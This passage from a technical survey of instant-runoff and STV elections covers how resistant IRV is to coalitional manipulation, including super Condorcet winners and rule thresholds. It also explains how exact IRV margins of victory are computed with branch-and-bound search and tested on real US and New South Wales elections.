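The 86-ballot election can illustrate both cases. Suppose each voter draws a ballot at random, with probabilities that match that election's proportions except for a tiny chance of every other ranking. B is expected to lead C by 26 to 20 in the second round, after which A wins. If three of the five D ballots name C second instead of B, B and C are expected to tie at 23. A then wins if C is eliminated, and C wins if B is eliminated. Reversing the result requires changing only half as many ballots as the random gap between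 B and C.

| Voters | Margin if B should lead C by 26 to 20 | Margin if B and C should be level at 23 |
|---|---|---|
| 86,000 | About 3,000 | Below about 210 in 95% of elections |
| 8,600,000 | About 300,000 | Below about 2,100 in 95% of elections |

A coalition that changes the winner must be at least as large as the margin. Since the margin grows without limit in both cases, the chance that any fixed number of voters can change the result tends to zero. This protection comes from rarity rather than computational difficulty, so it works equally well for plurality voting, where finding the best strategic vote is trivial.

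According to de Panafieu and colleagues, Xia later estimated that with uniformly random ballots, the probability that a coalition of at most $B$ voters can manipulate an election with $n$ voters essentially decreases as $B/\sqrt n$. If the electorate grows a hundredfold, the chance for a coalition of up to ten voters therefore falls to about a tenth of what it was.

Larger coalitions can succeed, usually with little computation. Walsh describes a theorem that Xia and Conitzer proved in 2008 for a large class of rules that includes IRV. As the number of voters grows, a coalition is almost always either too small to change the result or large enough to elect any candidate easily. The problem could often be difficult only for a narrow range of sizes in between.

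### Why IRV resists large coalitions

An election is open to coalitional manipulation if a coalition of any size, made up of voters who prefer some candidate *d* to the actual winner, could have made *d* win by changing their ballots. Earlier studies of random and real ballots repeatedly found that elections are open to such manipulation less often under IRV than under other common rules, but did little to explain why. Durand (2025) proposes an explanation in *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation*.

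Durand used a random model called perturbed culture. With probability $\theta$, each voter adopts the same fixed ranking, which puts candidate 1 first. Otherwise the voter picks a ranking uniformly at random. The model is impartial culture at $\theta = 0$, and all voters agree at $\theta = 1$. Each rule Durand studied has a critical value of $\theta$. As the number of voters grows, the probability that a coalition can manipulate the election tends to 1 below that value and to 0 above it.

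Plurality voting shows where such a threshold comes from. With $m$ candidates, candidate 1 should get a share $\theta + (1-\theta)/m$ of the votes and win. The voters who prefer some other candidate *c* to candidate 1 make up a share $(1-\theta)/2$, and their best plan is for all of them to vote for *c*. They succeed if

$$\frac{1-\theta}{2} > \theta + \frac{1-\theta}{m}, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad \theta < \frac{m-2}{3m-2}.$$

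With four candidates, the threshold is 20%. At $\theta = 10\%$, for example, candidate 1 has 32.5% of the votes, and the 45% who prefer *c* can outvote candidate 1's voters.

In a two-round system, the coalition must keep candidate 1 out of the runoff by putting both *c* and a third candidate ahead of candidate 1. This takes more votes, and the threshold falls to $(m-3)/(5m-3)$, or about 6% with four candidates.

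Under IRV, the threshold is zero for any number of candidates. When candidate 1 is among the $k$ remaining candidates, candidate 1 should have a share of $\theta + (1-\theta)/k$. This is more than the average share, $1/k$, so candidate 1 cannot be last. The coalition can't reduce candidate 1's share, because every voter counted in that share prefers candidate 1 to *c*.

Durand calls a candidate with this advantage a super Condorcet winner. Candidate *c* is one if, in every set $K$ of two or more candidates that includes *c*,

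$$t_K(c) > \frac{n}{|K|}.$$

An ordinary Condorcet winner, who beats every rival head to head, needs to meet this condition only for sets of two candidates. A super Condorcet winner *c* always wins under IRV, and no coalition can prevent it. To elect another candidate *d*, a coalition would have to get *c* eliminated while *d* was still in the race. In any such round, the voters whose honest ballots count for *c* all prefer *c* to *d*, so none of them will join the coalition. Their votes alone put *c* above the average tally, and the candidate with the smallest tally cannot be above the average.

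A super Condorcet winner need not lead in the first round. Durand (2026), in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, gives an example with eleven voters. Five rank B > A > C, four rank A > C > B, and two rank C > A > B. A has four first preferences, just above the average of 3⅔, and beats B by 6 to 5 and C by 9 to 2. To eliminate A in the first round, B's supporters would need B and C to get at least four votes each, but only seven voters rank either of them first.

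An election can be immune to manipulation and still have a narrow margin. In the 29-ballot election from the first section, B is a super Condorcet winner, but the margin is only 1.

### What happens when no candidate has an advantage

The threshold of zero means that any advantage for one ranking, however slight, protects IRV if the electorate is large enough. The smaller the advantage, the more voters this takes. Durand's bound on the probability of manipulation shrinks exponentially in $\theta^2 n$, so halving $\theta$ quadruples the number of voters needed for the same bound.

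At $\theta = 0$, the protection is only partial. de Panafieu and colleagues proved that with uniformly random ballots and a large electorate, IRV is almost always open to coalitional manipulation unless there is a super Condorcet winner. They then computed how often that leaves IRV vulnerable:

| Candidates | Limit of the share of elections open to manipulation |
|---|---|
| 3 | 16.9% |
| 4 | 34.7% |
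| 5 | 49.9% |
| 6 | 62.2% |
| 8 | 78.5% |
| 10 | 88.0% |
| 14 | 96.2% |

Simulations with 100,000 random elections per point agreed closely with these limits. The coalitions constructed in the proof need only slightly more than the order of $\sqrt n$ voters, a share of the electorate that approaches zero as $n$ grows.

Most other rules do even worse in this model. Plurality with runoff is equivalent to IRV with three candidates, but with four or more, its share tends to 100%. Kim and Roush proved in 1996 that the share also tends to 100% for maximin and for every rule that awards points by position, except veto. IRV therefore resists coalitions well compared with its competitors, but in absolute terms its resistance depends on one candidate having some advantage.

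### Vulnerability and complexity do not go together

In the 2026 paper, Durand computed thresholds for all the standard ranking-based rules. The table shows some of these thresholds alongside the difficulty of finding one strategic ballot, as listed by Conitzer and Walsh. A lower threshold means a smaller advantage is enough to protect the election.

| Rule | Finding one voter's strategic ballot | Threshold, 5 candidates | Threshold, 10 candidates |
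|---|---|---|---|
| IRV | NP-hard | 0 | 0 |
| Plurality with runoff | Easy | 9.1% | 14.9% |
| Maximin | Easy | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Ranked pairs | NP-hard | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Baldwin | NP-hard | 20.0% | 22.9% |
| Plurality | Easy | 23.1% | 28.6% |
| Copeland | Easy | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Borda | Easy | 50.0% | 72.7% |

Maximin and ranked pairs have the same threshold, although manipulation by a single voter is easy under maximin and NP-hard under ranked pairs. It is also NP-hard under Baldwin's rule, which has a higher threshold than maximin. IRV does well on both hardness and threshold, but for different reasons. Its hardness proof needs a long sequence of near-ties that one ballot can break, while its threshold depends on a super Condorcet winner, who is never close to elimination in a large electorate with a clear favourite.

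### Film ratings and real elections

Both of Durand's papers test the theory on two collections of real preferences. One contains Netflix ratings turned into rankings, and the other political elections gathered by FairVote, an American organisation that campaigns for ranked ballots. Both collections include slightly altered copies of the original elections.

| | Netflix | FairVote |
|---|---|---|
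| Original elections | 2,243 | 162 |
| Elections tested, including altered copies | 11,215 | 10,044 |
| Candidates | 3 to 11 | 3 to 11 |
| Voters | 1,000 to 91,880 | 1,560 to 299,107 |
| Has a Condorcet winner | 99.30% | 99.98% |
| Has a super Condorcet winner | 94.05% | 96.20% |
| No coalition can manipulate IRV | 95.87% | 96.30% |

Super Condorcet winners are thus common, and they account for nearly all the elections in which IRV is immune to manipulation. In the Netflix data, the share of elections open to manipulation under IRV stayed below 12% for every number of candidates. With eleven candidates and uniformly random ballots, the share would be about 91%. Real electorates usually have a candidate who is more popular than the rest, and the uniform model doesn't account for this.

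With five candidates, the order of the rules by threshold closely matched their order by actual vulnerability in both collections. Bucklin and Coombs were the main exceptions. Maximin and ranked pairs differed by less than half a percentage point.

The FairVote set comes from only 162 separate elections, so the 3.7% that a coalition could manipulate amount to about six elections. Many voters in these elections ranked only some of the candidates, and Durand filled in the rest of their ballots at random. The calculations also treat the ballots as sincere, although some voters may have voted strategically.

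The same data partly answer Walsh's question about coalitions. Durand used a program that classifies each election as manipulable, immune or undecided. Among elections with at least five candidates, Dodgson's rule had the most undecided cases, about 5%, so the program determined whether IRV was manipulable in at least about 95% of these elections, some with hundreds of thousands of voters.

The concept of a super Condorcet winner helps explain why this is feasible. With eleven candidates, checking whether the election's winner is a super Condorcet winner takes 1,023 comparisons, one for each possible set of remaining opponents. If the winner passes, there is no need to search the 39.9 million elimination orders, because no coalition can manipulate the result under any of them.

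The results do not extend to elections with dozens of candidates, for which no comparable study exists. Walsh reports that in earlier experiments, Coleman and Teague found that fairly small coalitions could change the elimination order, but that a simple greedy method failed to manipulate most random elections. A greedy method may fail because no manipulation exists or because it misses one, so these failures do not show that finding a manipulation is hard.

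### Does complexity protect elections?

Bartholdi and Orlin offered the hardness of manipulating IRV as a defence against strategic voters. Conitzer and Walsh reply that such results may "lull us into a false sense of security", because the elections that defeat every fast method may never arise in practice. For the defence to work, manipulation must usually be hard, and Walsh's experiments suggest that under IRV it is not usually hard for a single voter.

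A more modest version of the defence is more plausible. People vote without the help of a search program, and even an easy computation takes effort. De Panafieu and colleagues cite 2010 experiments by Van der Straeten and colleagues, which suggest that the effort of working out a profitable ballot under IRV can deter voters from trying. This deterrent comes from the limits of voters' patience and does not depend on NP-hardness. It would not stop a party that computes the ballots centrally and tells its supporters how to fill them in.

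Such a party would still have to coordinate many supporters, so de Panafieu and colleagues prefer to read the rate of coalitional manipulability as a measure of regret, meaning how often a group of sincere voters would look at the published ballots and wish they had voted differently. Real coalitions could presumably have planned in advance to change the result of fewer elections.

How often manipulation is possible also does not show how much a voter can gain from it. *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?* (Berker, Conitzer and colleagues, 2026) measures this gain by the number of extra copies of her honest ballot a voter would need to do at least as well as with her best lie. In the worst case, she needs $n-1$ copies under IRV with $n$ voters, enough to give her and her copies a majority, but only $m-2$ under the Borda count with $m$ candidates.

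One of their examples, with 13 voters, shows how this happens:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 (the strategic voter) | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 1 | 4, 1, 2, 3 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4, 1 |
| 3 | 3, 4, 1, 2 |
| 5 | 4, 3, 2, 1 |

With honest ballots, candidate 4 wins under IRV. If the strategic voter moves candidate 3 to the top, candidate 2 is eliminated before candidate 3, who then beats candidate 4 by 7 to 6. To be certain of doing at least as well with an honest ballot, whatever the tie-breaking rule, she would need twelve more voters like herself. Under Borda, she would need only two. IRV therefore looks much worse than Borda by this measure and much better by Durand's. These results are compatible because this measure describes the most extreme election, while Durand's describes how often any manipulation is possible.

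Xia points out that if strategic behaviour is typically easy to compute, margins may typically be easy to compute too. The theorem on the usual size of margins supports this only in part, because it gives the order of magnitude for an electorate of random voters, but an election official needs the margin for one particular set of ballots.

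## Exact IRV margins computed from real ballots

Blom and colleagues computed the exact margin of the 2013 Minneapolis mayoral election, 6,949 ballots, in 1.2 seconds. In principle, one can find the margin of any IRV election by solving the integer program described earlier for every elimination order that ends with a new winner, but with Minneapolis's 36 candidates there are about $3.6\times10^{41}$ such orders.

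IRV tallies depend only on which candidates remain, so one can compute the last few rounds of a count without specifying the order of the earlier eliminations. If producing those last rounds would require changing too many ballots, one can rule out every elimination order that ends with them at once.

### Building elimination orders from the end

Magrino and colleagues introduced a search that builds elimination orders backwards. An ending is the last part of an order. In the ending *B, A, C*, these are the last three candidates, B is eliminated, then A, and C wins. The search starts with one ending for each candidate except the actual winner and makes longer endings by adding one more candidate to the front.

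Evaluating an ending starts with removing every candidate outside it from the ballots. In the 86-ballot election from the first section, removing D leaves A with 40 votes, B with 26 and C with 20. The next step for the ending *B, A, C* is to find the smallest number of these shortened ballots that must change for B to be eliminated first and A second.

Many rankings have the same effect in this calculation. If the elimination order is A, B, C, the ballots [B, A, C] and [B, C] belong to the same group because both count for B until B is eliminated and then for C. A ballot can only move to candidates later in the order, so the set of candidates it will count for identifies its group. With $k$ candidates in the ending, there are $2^k$ groups, including one for ballots that count for nobody. Ten candidates give 1,024 groups, compared with 3.6 million complete rankings.

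For each group $g$, let $n_g$ be the number of ballots cast. The unknowns are $q_g$, the number of ballots changed into group $g$; $m_g$, the number changed from group $g$ into something else; and $y_g$, the number in the group afterwards. For an ending $c_1, c_2, \dots, c_k$, the linear program is

$$\text{minimise } \sum_g q_g$$

subject to

$$y_g = n_g + q_g - m_g \quad\text{for every group } g,$$

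$$\sum_g q_g = \sum_g m_g,$$

$$\sum_{g \text{ counts for } c_i \text{ in round } i} y_g \;\le\; \sum_{g \text{ counts for } c_j \text{ in round } i} y_g \quad\text{whenever } i<j,$$

with $q_g \ge 0$, $0 \le m_g \le n_g$, and $y_g$ between 0 and the total number of ballots. The first constraint keeps account of each group, and the second keeps the total number of ballots the same. The third makes each candidate leave on schedule, because in round $i$ candidate $c_i$ may not have more votes than anyone who should outlast $c_i$.

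For *B, A, C*, 26 of the 86 ballots count for B and then C, 40 count for A and then C, and 20 count for C throughout. B can be eliminated in the first of these rounds only if it has no more votes than C. Moving $x$ ballots from B's group to C's must therefore give $26-x \le 20+x$, and the smallest such $x$ is 3. A is then eliminated with 40 votes to C's 46, so the value of the ending is 3.

A linear program allows fractional values, which makes it much faster to solve than an integer program. Allowing fractions cannot raise the minimum, so the result, rounded up, is still a lower bound on the integer program's minimum.

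### Why the value of an ending is a lower bound

Suppose that changing $k$ ballots in the full election produces a complete order with the chosen ending. If we delete the candidates outside the ending from both the original and the changed ballots, at most $k$ of the shortened ballots differ. The shortened changed ballots give the same tallies as the last rounds of the full changed count, because only the candidates in the ending are still standing in those rounds. So $k$ changes are enough to force the ending in the shortened election. The linear program finds the smallest number of changes that is enough, so its value is at most $k$.

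The search can therefore use an ending's value as a lower bound for every complete order that finishes with it. A complete order leaves no candidates to strike off, so its value is the number of changes that the order requires.

This search is a branch-and-bound algorithm. It keeps an upper bound on the margin, initially the last-round margin. It always extends the ending with the lowest value and discards any ending whose value is at least the upper bound. When it reaches a complete order with a value below the upper bound, that value becomes the new upper bound. The search stops when no endings remain, and the upper bound is then the margin.

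In the 86-ballot election, the upper bound starts at 17. The single-candidate endings *B*, *C* and *D* each have value 0, because a lone candidate wins without any changes. The search then solves 20 linear programs:

| New winner | Endings and their values |
|---|---|
| D | *A, D* 38; *B, D* 28; *C, D* 38 |
| B | *A, B* 17; *C, B* 17; *D, B* 0; *A, D, B* 32; *C, D, B* 32 |
| C, two or three candidates | *A, C* 0; *B, C* 0; *D, C* 0; *B, A, C* 3; *D, A, C* 0; *A, B, C* 12; *D, B, C* 0; *A, D, C* 18; *B, D, C* 8 |
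| C, complete orders | *B, D, A, C* 8; *A, D, B, C* 19; *D, B, A, C* 3 |

The three single-candidate endings bring the search tree to 23 nodes. The first complete order lowers the upper bound to 8, and *D, B, A, C* lowers it to 3.

Most of this work goes into endings with value 0, such as *B, C*. C easily beats B when only the two of them remain, so no ballots have to change. But A must be eliminated before then, and A starts with 40 first preferences. The linear program cannot count the ballot changes needed to eliminate A because A is no longer on the shortened ballots.

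### A bound from first preferences

Blom and colleagues added a second lower bound that, unlike the first, counts the ballot changes needed to eliminate the earlier losers. When a candidate $e$ outside the ending is eliminated, every candidate $c$ inside it is still standing.

At that moment $e$ has at least $f(e)$ votes, its first-preference count, since a candidate only gains ballots before being eliminated. Candidate $c$ has at most the ballots that rank $c$ above $e$ and above everyone else in the ending, since any other candidates still standing can only take ballots away from $c$. If $\pi$ is the set of candidates in the ending, this maximum is the tally $t_{\pi\cup\{e\}}(c)$.

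For $e$ to leave before $c$, $f(e)$ must be no larger than this maximum. Since one changed ballot narrows the gap by at most two, the number of changes is at least

$$\left\lceil \frac{f(e) - t_{\pi\cup\{e\}}(c)}{2} \right\rceil,$$

or zero if this is negative. The bound for the ending is the largest such number over all pairs of $c$ and $e$.

For *B, C*, the outsider A has 40 first preferences. C has 20 votes when A, B and C are standing, so the bound is 10. The hand calculation in the first section used the same comparisons to show that two changes could not unseat A.

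Blom and colleagues also tested a looser version, which counts all the ballots that rank $c$ above $e$. For the ending *A, C* and the outsider B, 60 ballots rank C above B, which is more than B's 21 first preferences, so the looser bound is 0. But 40 of those ballots count for A while A is standing, which leaves C with only 20, so the tighter bound is 1.

The new bound takes no account of the order within an ending, which the linear program handles. The improved search therefore uses whichever is larger, and it skips the linear program if the new bound alone is enough to discard the ending. A longer ending also inherits the bound of the shorter one it extends. On the 86 ballots, the search now goes as follows:

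| Ending | Bound from first preferences | Linear program | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| *B* | 7 | Not solved | Waits, never extended |
| *C* | 0 | Not solved | Extended |
| *D* | 18 | Not solved | Discarded, since 18 exceeds 17 |
| *A, C* | 1 | 0 | Extended |
| *B, C* | 10 | 0 | Waits, never extended |
| *D, C* | 18 | Not solved | Discarded |
| *B, A, C* | 1, inherited | 3 | Extended |
| *D, A, C* | 8 | 0 | Waits, never extended |
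| *D, B, A, C* | 3, inherited | 3 | Margin found |

Once the upper bound falls to 3, the search stops because the remaining endings have lower bounds of 7, 8 and 10. It has visited 9 nodes and solved 5 linear programs, compared with 23 nodes and 20 linear programs for the older search.

In the 2016 version of their paper, Blom and colleagues postponed solving each ending's linear program further, until the search picks that ending to extend, so many of the programs are never solved.

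### The test on 29 US elections

Blom and colleagues ran both searches on 29 elections held in the United States between 2007 and 2014, with a limit of 12 hours for each. The older search finished 26 of them, and the new one finished all 29, none in more than about five seconds. These are the contests with the most candidates, along with a smaller one from Pierce County in Washington state:

| Election | Candidates | Ballots | Linear programs, old and new | Time, old and new |
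|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minneapolis mayor, 2013 | 36 | 79,415 | unfinished; 2 | over 12 hours; 1.2 s |
| San Francisco mayor, 2007 | 18 | 149,465 | unfinished; 94 | over 12 hours; 1.3 s |
| Oakland mayor, 2014 | 17 | 101,431 | unfinished; 234 | over 12 hours; 5.1 s |
| Oakland mayor, 2010 | 11 | 122,268 | 26,195; 4 | 91 s; 0.02 s |
| Aspen council, 2009 | 11 | 2,544 | 15,109; 224 | 65 s; 1.0 s |
| Pierce County assessor, 2008 | 7 | 312,771 | 312; 19 | 0.1 s; 0.01 s |

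Blom and colleagues later raised the time limit to 72 hours, but the older search still failed on the same three mayoral races. They also used the new search to compute the margins of all 93 seats in the 2015 New South Wales lower house election, each in less than 0.04 seconds. The older search took almost six minutes on its slowest seat, Murray, where it solved 23,768 linear programs, compared with two for the new search.

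The number of ballots has little effect on computing time, since thousands of identical ballots fall into one group. Pierce County had over a hundred times as many ballots as Aspen, but its margin took a hundredth of the time to compute.

The tighter bound takes longer to compute, so solving fewer linear programs is not always faster. For San Francisco in 2007, the looser bound required 970 linear programs instead of 94 but finished slightly sooner, in 1.14 seconds. For Oakland in 2014, the looser bound took one second and the tighter bound took five. In most of the elections, the tighter bound was at least as fast.

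Margins may be easier to compute for political elections than for other rankings. Blom and colleagues applied the search to 261 data sets from PrefLib with a limit of 30 minutes, and it did not find the exact margin in time for ten of them. The lower and upper bounds it had reached were at most nine votes apart in seven of these and between 22 and 789 votes apart in the other three.

### Contests closer than the last round

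In 26 of the 29 US elections and 89 of the 93 seats in New South Wales, the exact margin equalled the last-round margin. These are the seven exceptions:

| Election | Ballots | Exact margin | Last-round margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspen council, 2009 | 2,544 | 35 | 162 |
| Oakland council, district 3, 2012 | 26,761 | 386 | 684 |
| Pierce County assessor, 2008 | 312,771 | 1,111 | 3,650 |
| Lismore, New South Wales, 2015 | 47,208 | 209 | 1,173 |
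| Ballina, New South Wales, 2015 | 47,865 | 1,130 | 1,267 |
| Maitland, New South Wales, 2015 | 47,933 | 4,012 | 5,446 |
| Willoughby, New South Wales, 2015 | 47,370 | 10,160 | 10,247 |

The difference is proportionally largest in Lismore, where the last-round margin is more than five times the true margin, and tiny in Willoughby. Aspen's rules differed from IRV in the first round, so its figures describe an IRV count of its ballots rather than the city's actual count.

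The seat of Balmain in New South Wales shows how such a gap arises. In 2011 the Greens won the last round by 19,141 votes to the Liberals' 16,664, a last-round margin of 1,239. With three candidates left, however, the Greens had 14,584 votes and Labor 13,809. Changing 388 ballots would have brought Labor level with the Greens, who could then have been eliminated. After Labor was eliminated instead, the Greens gained 4,557 votes and the Liberals only 1,371, so the Greens won the last round by much more than they had led Labor.

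The last-round margin is probably larger than the true margin if the winner was nearly eliminated earlier, or if a candidate who nearly reached the last round would have beaten the winner there. Such contests seem uncommon, making up 6% of these 122 elections, but the last round alone is not enough to identify them.

### Bounds that take polynomial time

Before the improved search existed, two groups had looked for bounds that a computer could find quickly in any election. *Estimating the Margin of Victory for Instant-Runoff Voting* (Cary, 2011) proposed an upper bound, which is the fewest ballot changes needed to eliminate the winner in any single round. For the 86 ballots the bound is 12, because eliminating A while A, B and C are standing means cutting A's votes from 40 to 28, so that A has at most a third of the total. The true margin is 3, because changing 3 ballots can make C, instead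 of B, A's last opponent without changing A's votes, and C then wins.

Cary's lower bound relies on removing candidates in groups. If several candidates together have fewer votes than any other candidate, they will all be eliminated before anyone else, and their order doesn't affect the winner, so one can remove them in a single step. That step stays valid as long as ballot changes don't close the gap between the group's combined total and the weakest remaining candidate's total. Half the smallest gap across all steps is therefore a lower bound on the margin. The best grouping makes that smallest gap as large as possible.

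On the 86 ballots, the gap is 15 when D is eliminated alone, 6 when C is eliminated, and 34 when B is eliminated. Half the smallest gap is 3, which is the exact margin. In the 2010 race for mayor of Oakland, eliminating candidates one at a time produces a gap of only 83 votes in the third round, between candidates with no chance of winning. Eliminating the bottom eight together raises the smallest gap to 1,627, and eliminating only the bottom seven together raises it to 2,025. Half of this, rounded up, gives a lower bound of 1,013 ballots, which is also the exact margin.

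*Risk-limiting Audits and the Margin of Victory in Nonplurality Elections* (Sarwate, Checkoway and Shacham, 2013) uses this lower bound and adds a greedy upper bound. For each losing candidate, the method runs the count until that candidate is about to be eliminated. It then moves just enough ballots from the weakest other remaining candidate to prevent the elimination, and continues until the original winner loses. It chooses which ballots to move by a rule of thumb, so the total may be larger than necessary. On the 86 ballots, it keeps C in the count by moving four ballots from B, one more than the margin because it aims for an outright win instead of a tie.

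Sarwate and colleagues counted a changed ballot as two errors. The table halves their bounds to make them comparable with the exact margins computed by Blom and colleagues:

| Election | Lower bound | Exact margin | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland mayor, 2010 | 1,013 | 1,013 | 1,013 |
| San Francisco mayor, 2007 | 34,030 | 50,837 | 50,838 |
| Oakland council, district 4, 2010 | 66 | 2,329 | 2,329 |
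| Pierce County assessor, 2008 | 138 | 1,111 | 3,650 |
| Aspen council, 2009 | 4 | 35 | 162 |

The lower bound equalled the true margin in 18 of the 31 elections with known margins. In the other 13, it fell short by 0.3% to 9.5% of the ballots cast. The largest shortfall was in Oakland's district 4, where Melanie Helby had 3,017 votes in the fifth round and Daniel Afford had 2,886. Neither was close to winning, but their combined total was too large for them to be eliminated together, so the lower bound is based on the 131-vote difference between them.

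The upper bound was usually within a ballot or so of the margin. The exceptions were Aspen and Pierce County, the two elections in the table where the last-round margin was also wrong, so an official who relied on the upper bound would be misled in the contests that need the most care. In some elections the two bounds are so far apart that they are almost useless. In a 22-candidate race for a seat on San Francisco's board of supervisors in 2010, they put the margin between 1 and 222 ballots.

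A fast bound can also reduce the work in an exact search. On the 86 ballots, if the search by Blom and colleagues started from the greedy upper bound of 4 instead of 17, it would immediately discard three more endings and solve three linear programs instead of five.

No fast method can give a close estimate in every election unless P = NP. Xia's proof had ruled out only guarantees better than a factor of two. Hillebrand, Manurangsi and colleagues (2026), studying how to announce a winner without revealing individual votes, proved in *Decisive Margins in Differentially Private Voting* that approximating the IRV margin within a factor of $n^{1-\zeta}$ is NP-hard for any constant $\zeta>0$, where $n$ is the number of voters. The margin always lies between 1 and $n$, so an estimate within a factor of $n$ is trivial, and fast methods cannot guarantee anything substantially better. Both theorems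 concern the worst case, and the bounds in the table are far tighter than these limits on most real ballots.

### Lost ballots and surplus ballots

The margin is defined for a fixed total number of ballots. If a ballot box has gone missing, the relevant measure is instead the smallest number of added ballots that could change the winner. If some people have voted twice and nobody knows which ballots are theirs, it is the smallest number of removed ballots that could change the winner.

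Blom and colleagues adapted the search to cases where ballots are only added or only removed. Adding or removing a ballot narrows a gap by only one vote, so they dropped the division by two from the last-round margin and from the bound on first preferences. They also removed the linear program's constraint that keeps the total number of ballots constant. For additions, they set every $m_g$ to zero. For removals, they set every $q_g$ to zero and minimised the sum of the $m_g$.

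If officials know that at most $L$ ballots are missing, the search can start with an upper bound of $L+1$ and discard everything that needs more than $L$ additions. If it returns $L+1$, the missing ballots could not have changed the winner.

On the 86 ballots, changing the winner takes six additions, as an earlier section explained. It also takes six removals, but only if C wins two tie-breaks. Removing six of the ballots that count for B in the second round leaves B and C tied at 20. If B is then eliminated, C rises to 40 and ties with A. Without relying on ties, changing the winner takes seven additions or nine removals. Seven of the removed ballots come from B, but they would have transferred to C in the next round, so C reaches only 39 and two of A's 40 ballots must also be removed.

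In all 29 US elections, the addition-only margin was either twice the ordinary margin or one less than that. For Aspen it was 70, against an ordinary margin of 35. The deletion-only margin equalled the addition-only margin in 26 of the 28 elections for which Blom and colleagues report both. It was smaller in the other two, Oakland in 2014 (18,283 against 20,402) and San Francisco in 2007 (100,492 against 101,674). The running times were similar to those for the ordinary margin.

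### How many votes a particular candidate needs

*Computing the Margin of Victory in Preferential Parliamentary Elections* (2017) builds on the same search to study elections of whole parliaments, in which voters fill many seats at once.

Campaigns have a different interest in these calculations from officials, since they care which candidate replaces the winner. Deshpande, Garg and Jacobson (2024), in *Optimal Strategies in Ranked Choice Voting*, computed the fewest new ballots that would let a given candidate win, or finish in the top few places. Their example is the 2020 race for San Francisco's District 7, where the last three candidates stood as follows:

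| | Engardio | Melgar | Nguyen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three candidates left | 14,119 | 11,652 | 10,855 |
| After Nguyen leaves | 16,370 | 18,561 | |
| If Melgar left instead | 18,169 | | 16,563 |

Engardio would have needed 2,192 more first preferences to beat Melgar. But 798 more votes for Nguyen would have eliminated Melgar, and Engardio would then have beaten Nguyen. The last-round margin of 1,096 therefore overstates the actual margin here too, since moving 399 ballots from Melgar to Nguyen would have been enough to defeat Melgar.

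For a fixed elimination order, Deshpande and colleagues go through the rounds and add just enough ballots to keep each candidate in the race as long as the order requires, without using linear programs. When a candidate who received added ballots is eliminated, later names on those ballots can help another candidate, much as in the coalition method described earlier.

To reduce the number of elimination orders to check, the method first removes candidates who cannot affect the result. Suppose a campaign can add at most $B$ ballots. A group of weak candidates can be removed if none of them would catch anyone outside the group, even with $B$ extra votes and all the transfers from the rest of the group. Everyone in the group is then eliminated before everyone else, whatever the added ballots look like, and the order of elimination within the group does not affect the result. Unlike ignoring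 anyone with less than 5% of the vote, removing candidates this way cannot change the answer.

They applied the method to a September 2023 poll in which 801 Republican voters ranked 13 candidates for the 2024 presidential nomination. The test removed eight candidates in 20 seconds, and finding the best strategy for each remaining candidate took about a second more. They estimated that the same calculation with all 13 candidates would have taken 1,186 days. When they resampled the respondents to imitate polling error, the test removed at least seven candidates in 98% of the samples, with $B$ set at 5% of the votes.

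Donald Trump won the simulated count and Nikki Haley came second. To win, Haley would have needed 24.8% more ballots, all ranking her first, but Ron DeSantis would have needed only 12.87% and Vivek Ramaswamy 17.75%. The runner-up in an IRV count is therefore not always the candidate closest to winning. The smallest addition that would have put Ramaswamy in the top two was 1.25% more votes for Chris Christie. Deshpande and colleagues warn that this strategy is risky when polls are uncertain, since it could help another rival instead.

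### What allows pruning, and what would prevent it

The number of candidates is a poor guide to how hard an election's margin is to compute. Computing the margin took two linear programs for Minneapolis, which had 36 candidates, and 224 for Aspen, which had 11. A complete elimination order for Minneapolis would have involved $2^{36}$ groups, or about 69 billion, but the search ended far short of one after only two linear programs.

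Two features of real elections seem to explain this. One is that most candidates have few votes and the leaders have many. If an ending keeps a minor candidate to the last rounds, some leader must be eliminated while that candidate is still standing. The leader's first preferences alone then make the bound large, often when the ending contains only one or two candidates, so the search can discard all the elimination orders with that ending at once.

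The other is that most contests come down to two candidates. Sarwate and colleagues found that in every election they examined except Burlington's 2009 mayoral race, the IRV winner would also have beaten each rival head to head. Where they could compute the exact margin, it was nearly always the winner's narrowest head-to-head lead. In such elections, the last-round margin is usually the exact margin, and the search only has to confirm that no other elimination order can be reached by changing fewer ballots.

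The search solved 94 linear programs for San Francisco's 2007 election but only two for Minneapolis, possibly because San Francisco's result was so one-sided. The winner there led the last round by 101,674 votes, so the search began with an upper bound of 50,837 and could discard an ending of the elimination order only if its lower bound was at least that high.

The search would be slow if many candidates had almost equal tallies from round to round. The differences $f(e)-t_{\pi\cup\{e\}}(c)$ would then be close to zero or negative for most endings, and the linear programs would also return small values. If the last-round margin were also much larger than the true margin, the search would discard almost no endings early.

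Xia's elections have all these properties. In the election built from 100 triples, the search must determine whether the margin is 1, so bounds that are off by one ballot are useless. The programs would also be enormous, since an ending with 100 candidates has $2^{100}$ groups.

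## Bounds on margins in multi-seat STV elections

The IRV search builds elimination orders from the end because the tallies in the last rounds depend only on which candidates remain. Under STV, tallies also depend on what happened in earlier rounds, so a search has to start from the first round and track the fractions of votes from there. Programs can now find exact margins in many STV contests, but in some large ones they can find only a lower bound and an upper bound almost 200 times as large.

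### How a tally depends on earlier rounds

The three-seat election that Blom, Ek and colleagues (2025) use as an example, described in the first section, shows the problem. It has 1,230 ballots and a quota of 308:

| Ballots | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 250 | A |
| 120 | B, A, C |
| 400 | C, D |
| 110 | C, E, D |
| 350 | E |

C's ballots transfer at a value of about 0.396 each. After C and E are elected, A has 250 votes, B has 120 and D has 202, so B is eliminated and A wins the last seat.

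The IRV method would evaluate this final stage by deleting C and E from every ballot. All 510 of C's ballots would then count for D at full value, and D would lead A by 510 to 250. In the actual count, those ballots give D only 202 votes, because the other 308 were used to elect C. D's correct tally therefore cannot be determined from the list of remaining candidates alone.

Knowing that C and E took the first two seats, in that order, is not enough either. The 110 ballots that read [C, E, D] skip E because E already has a quota when C's surplus is transferred. If 42 of E's supporters vote for A instead, E has 308 votes, which is exactly a quota, so the ballots still skip E and D still receives 202 votes. If one more E supporter, whose ballot does not mention D, also switches to A, E has 307 votes and the ballots no longer skip E. They give E about 44 votes, enough to pass the quota and take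 the second seat as before. E's surplus then passes about five of those votes to D, who ends up with 164 votes instead of 202.

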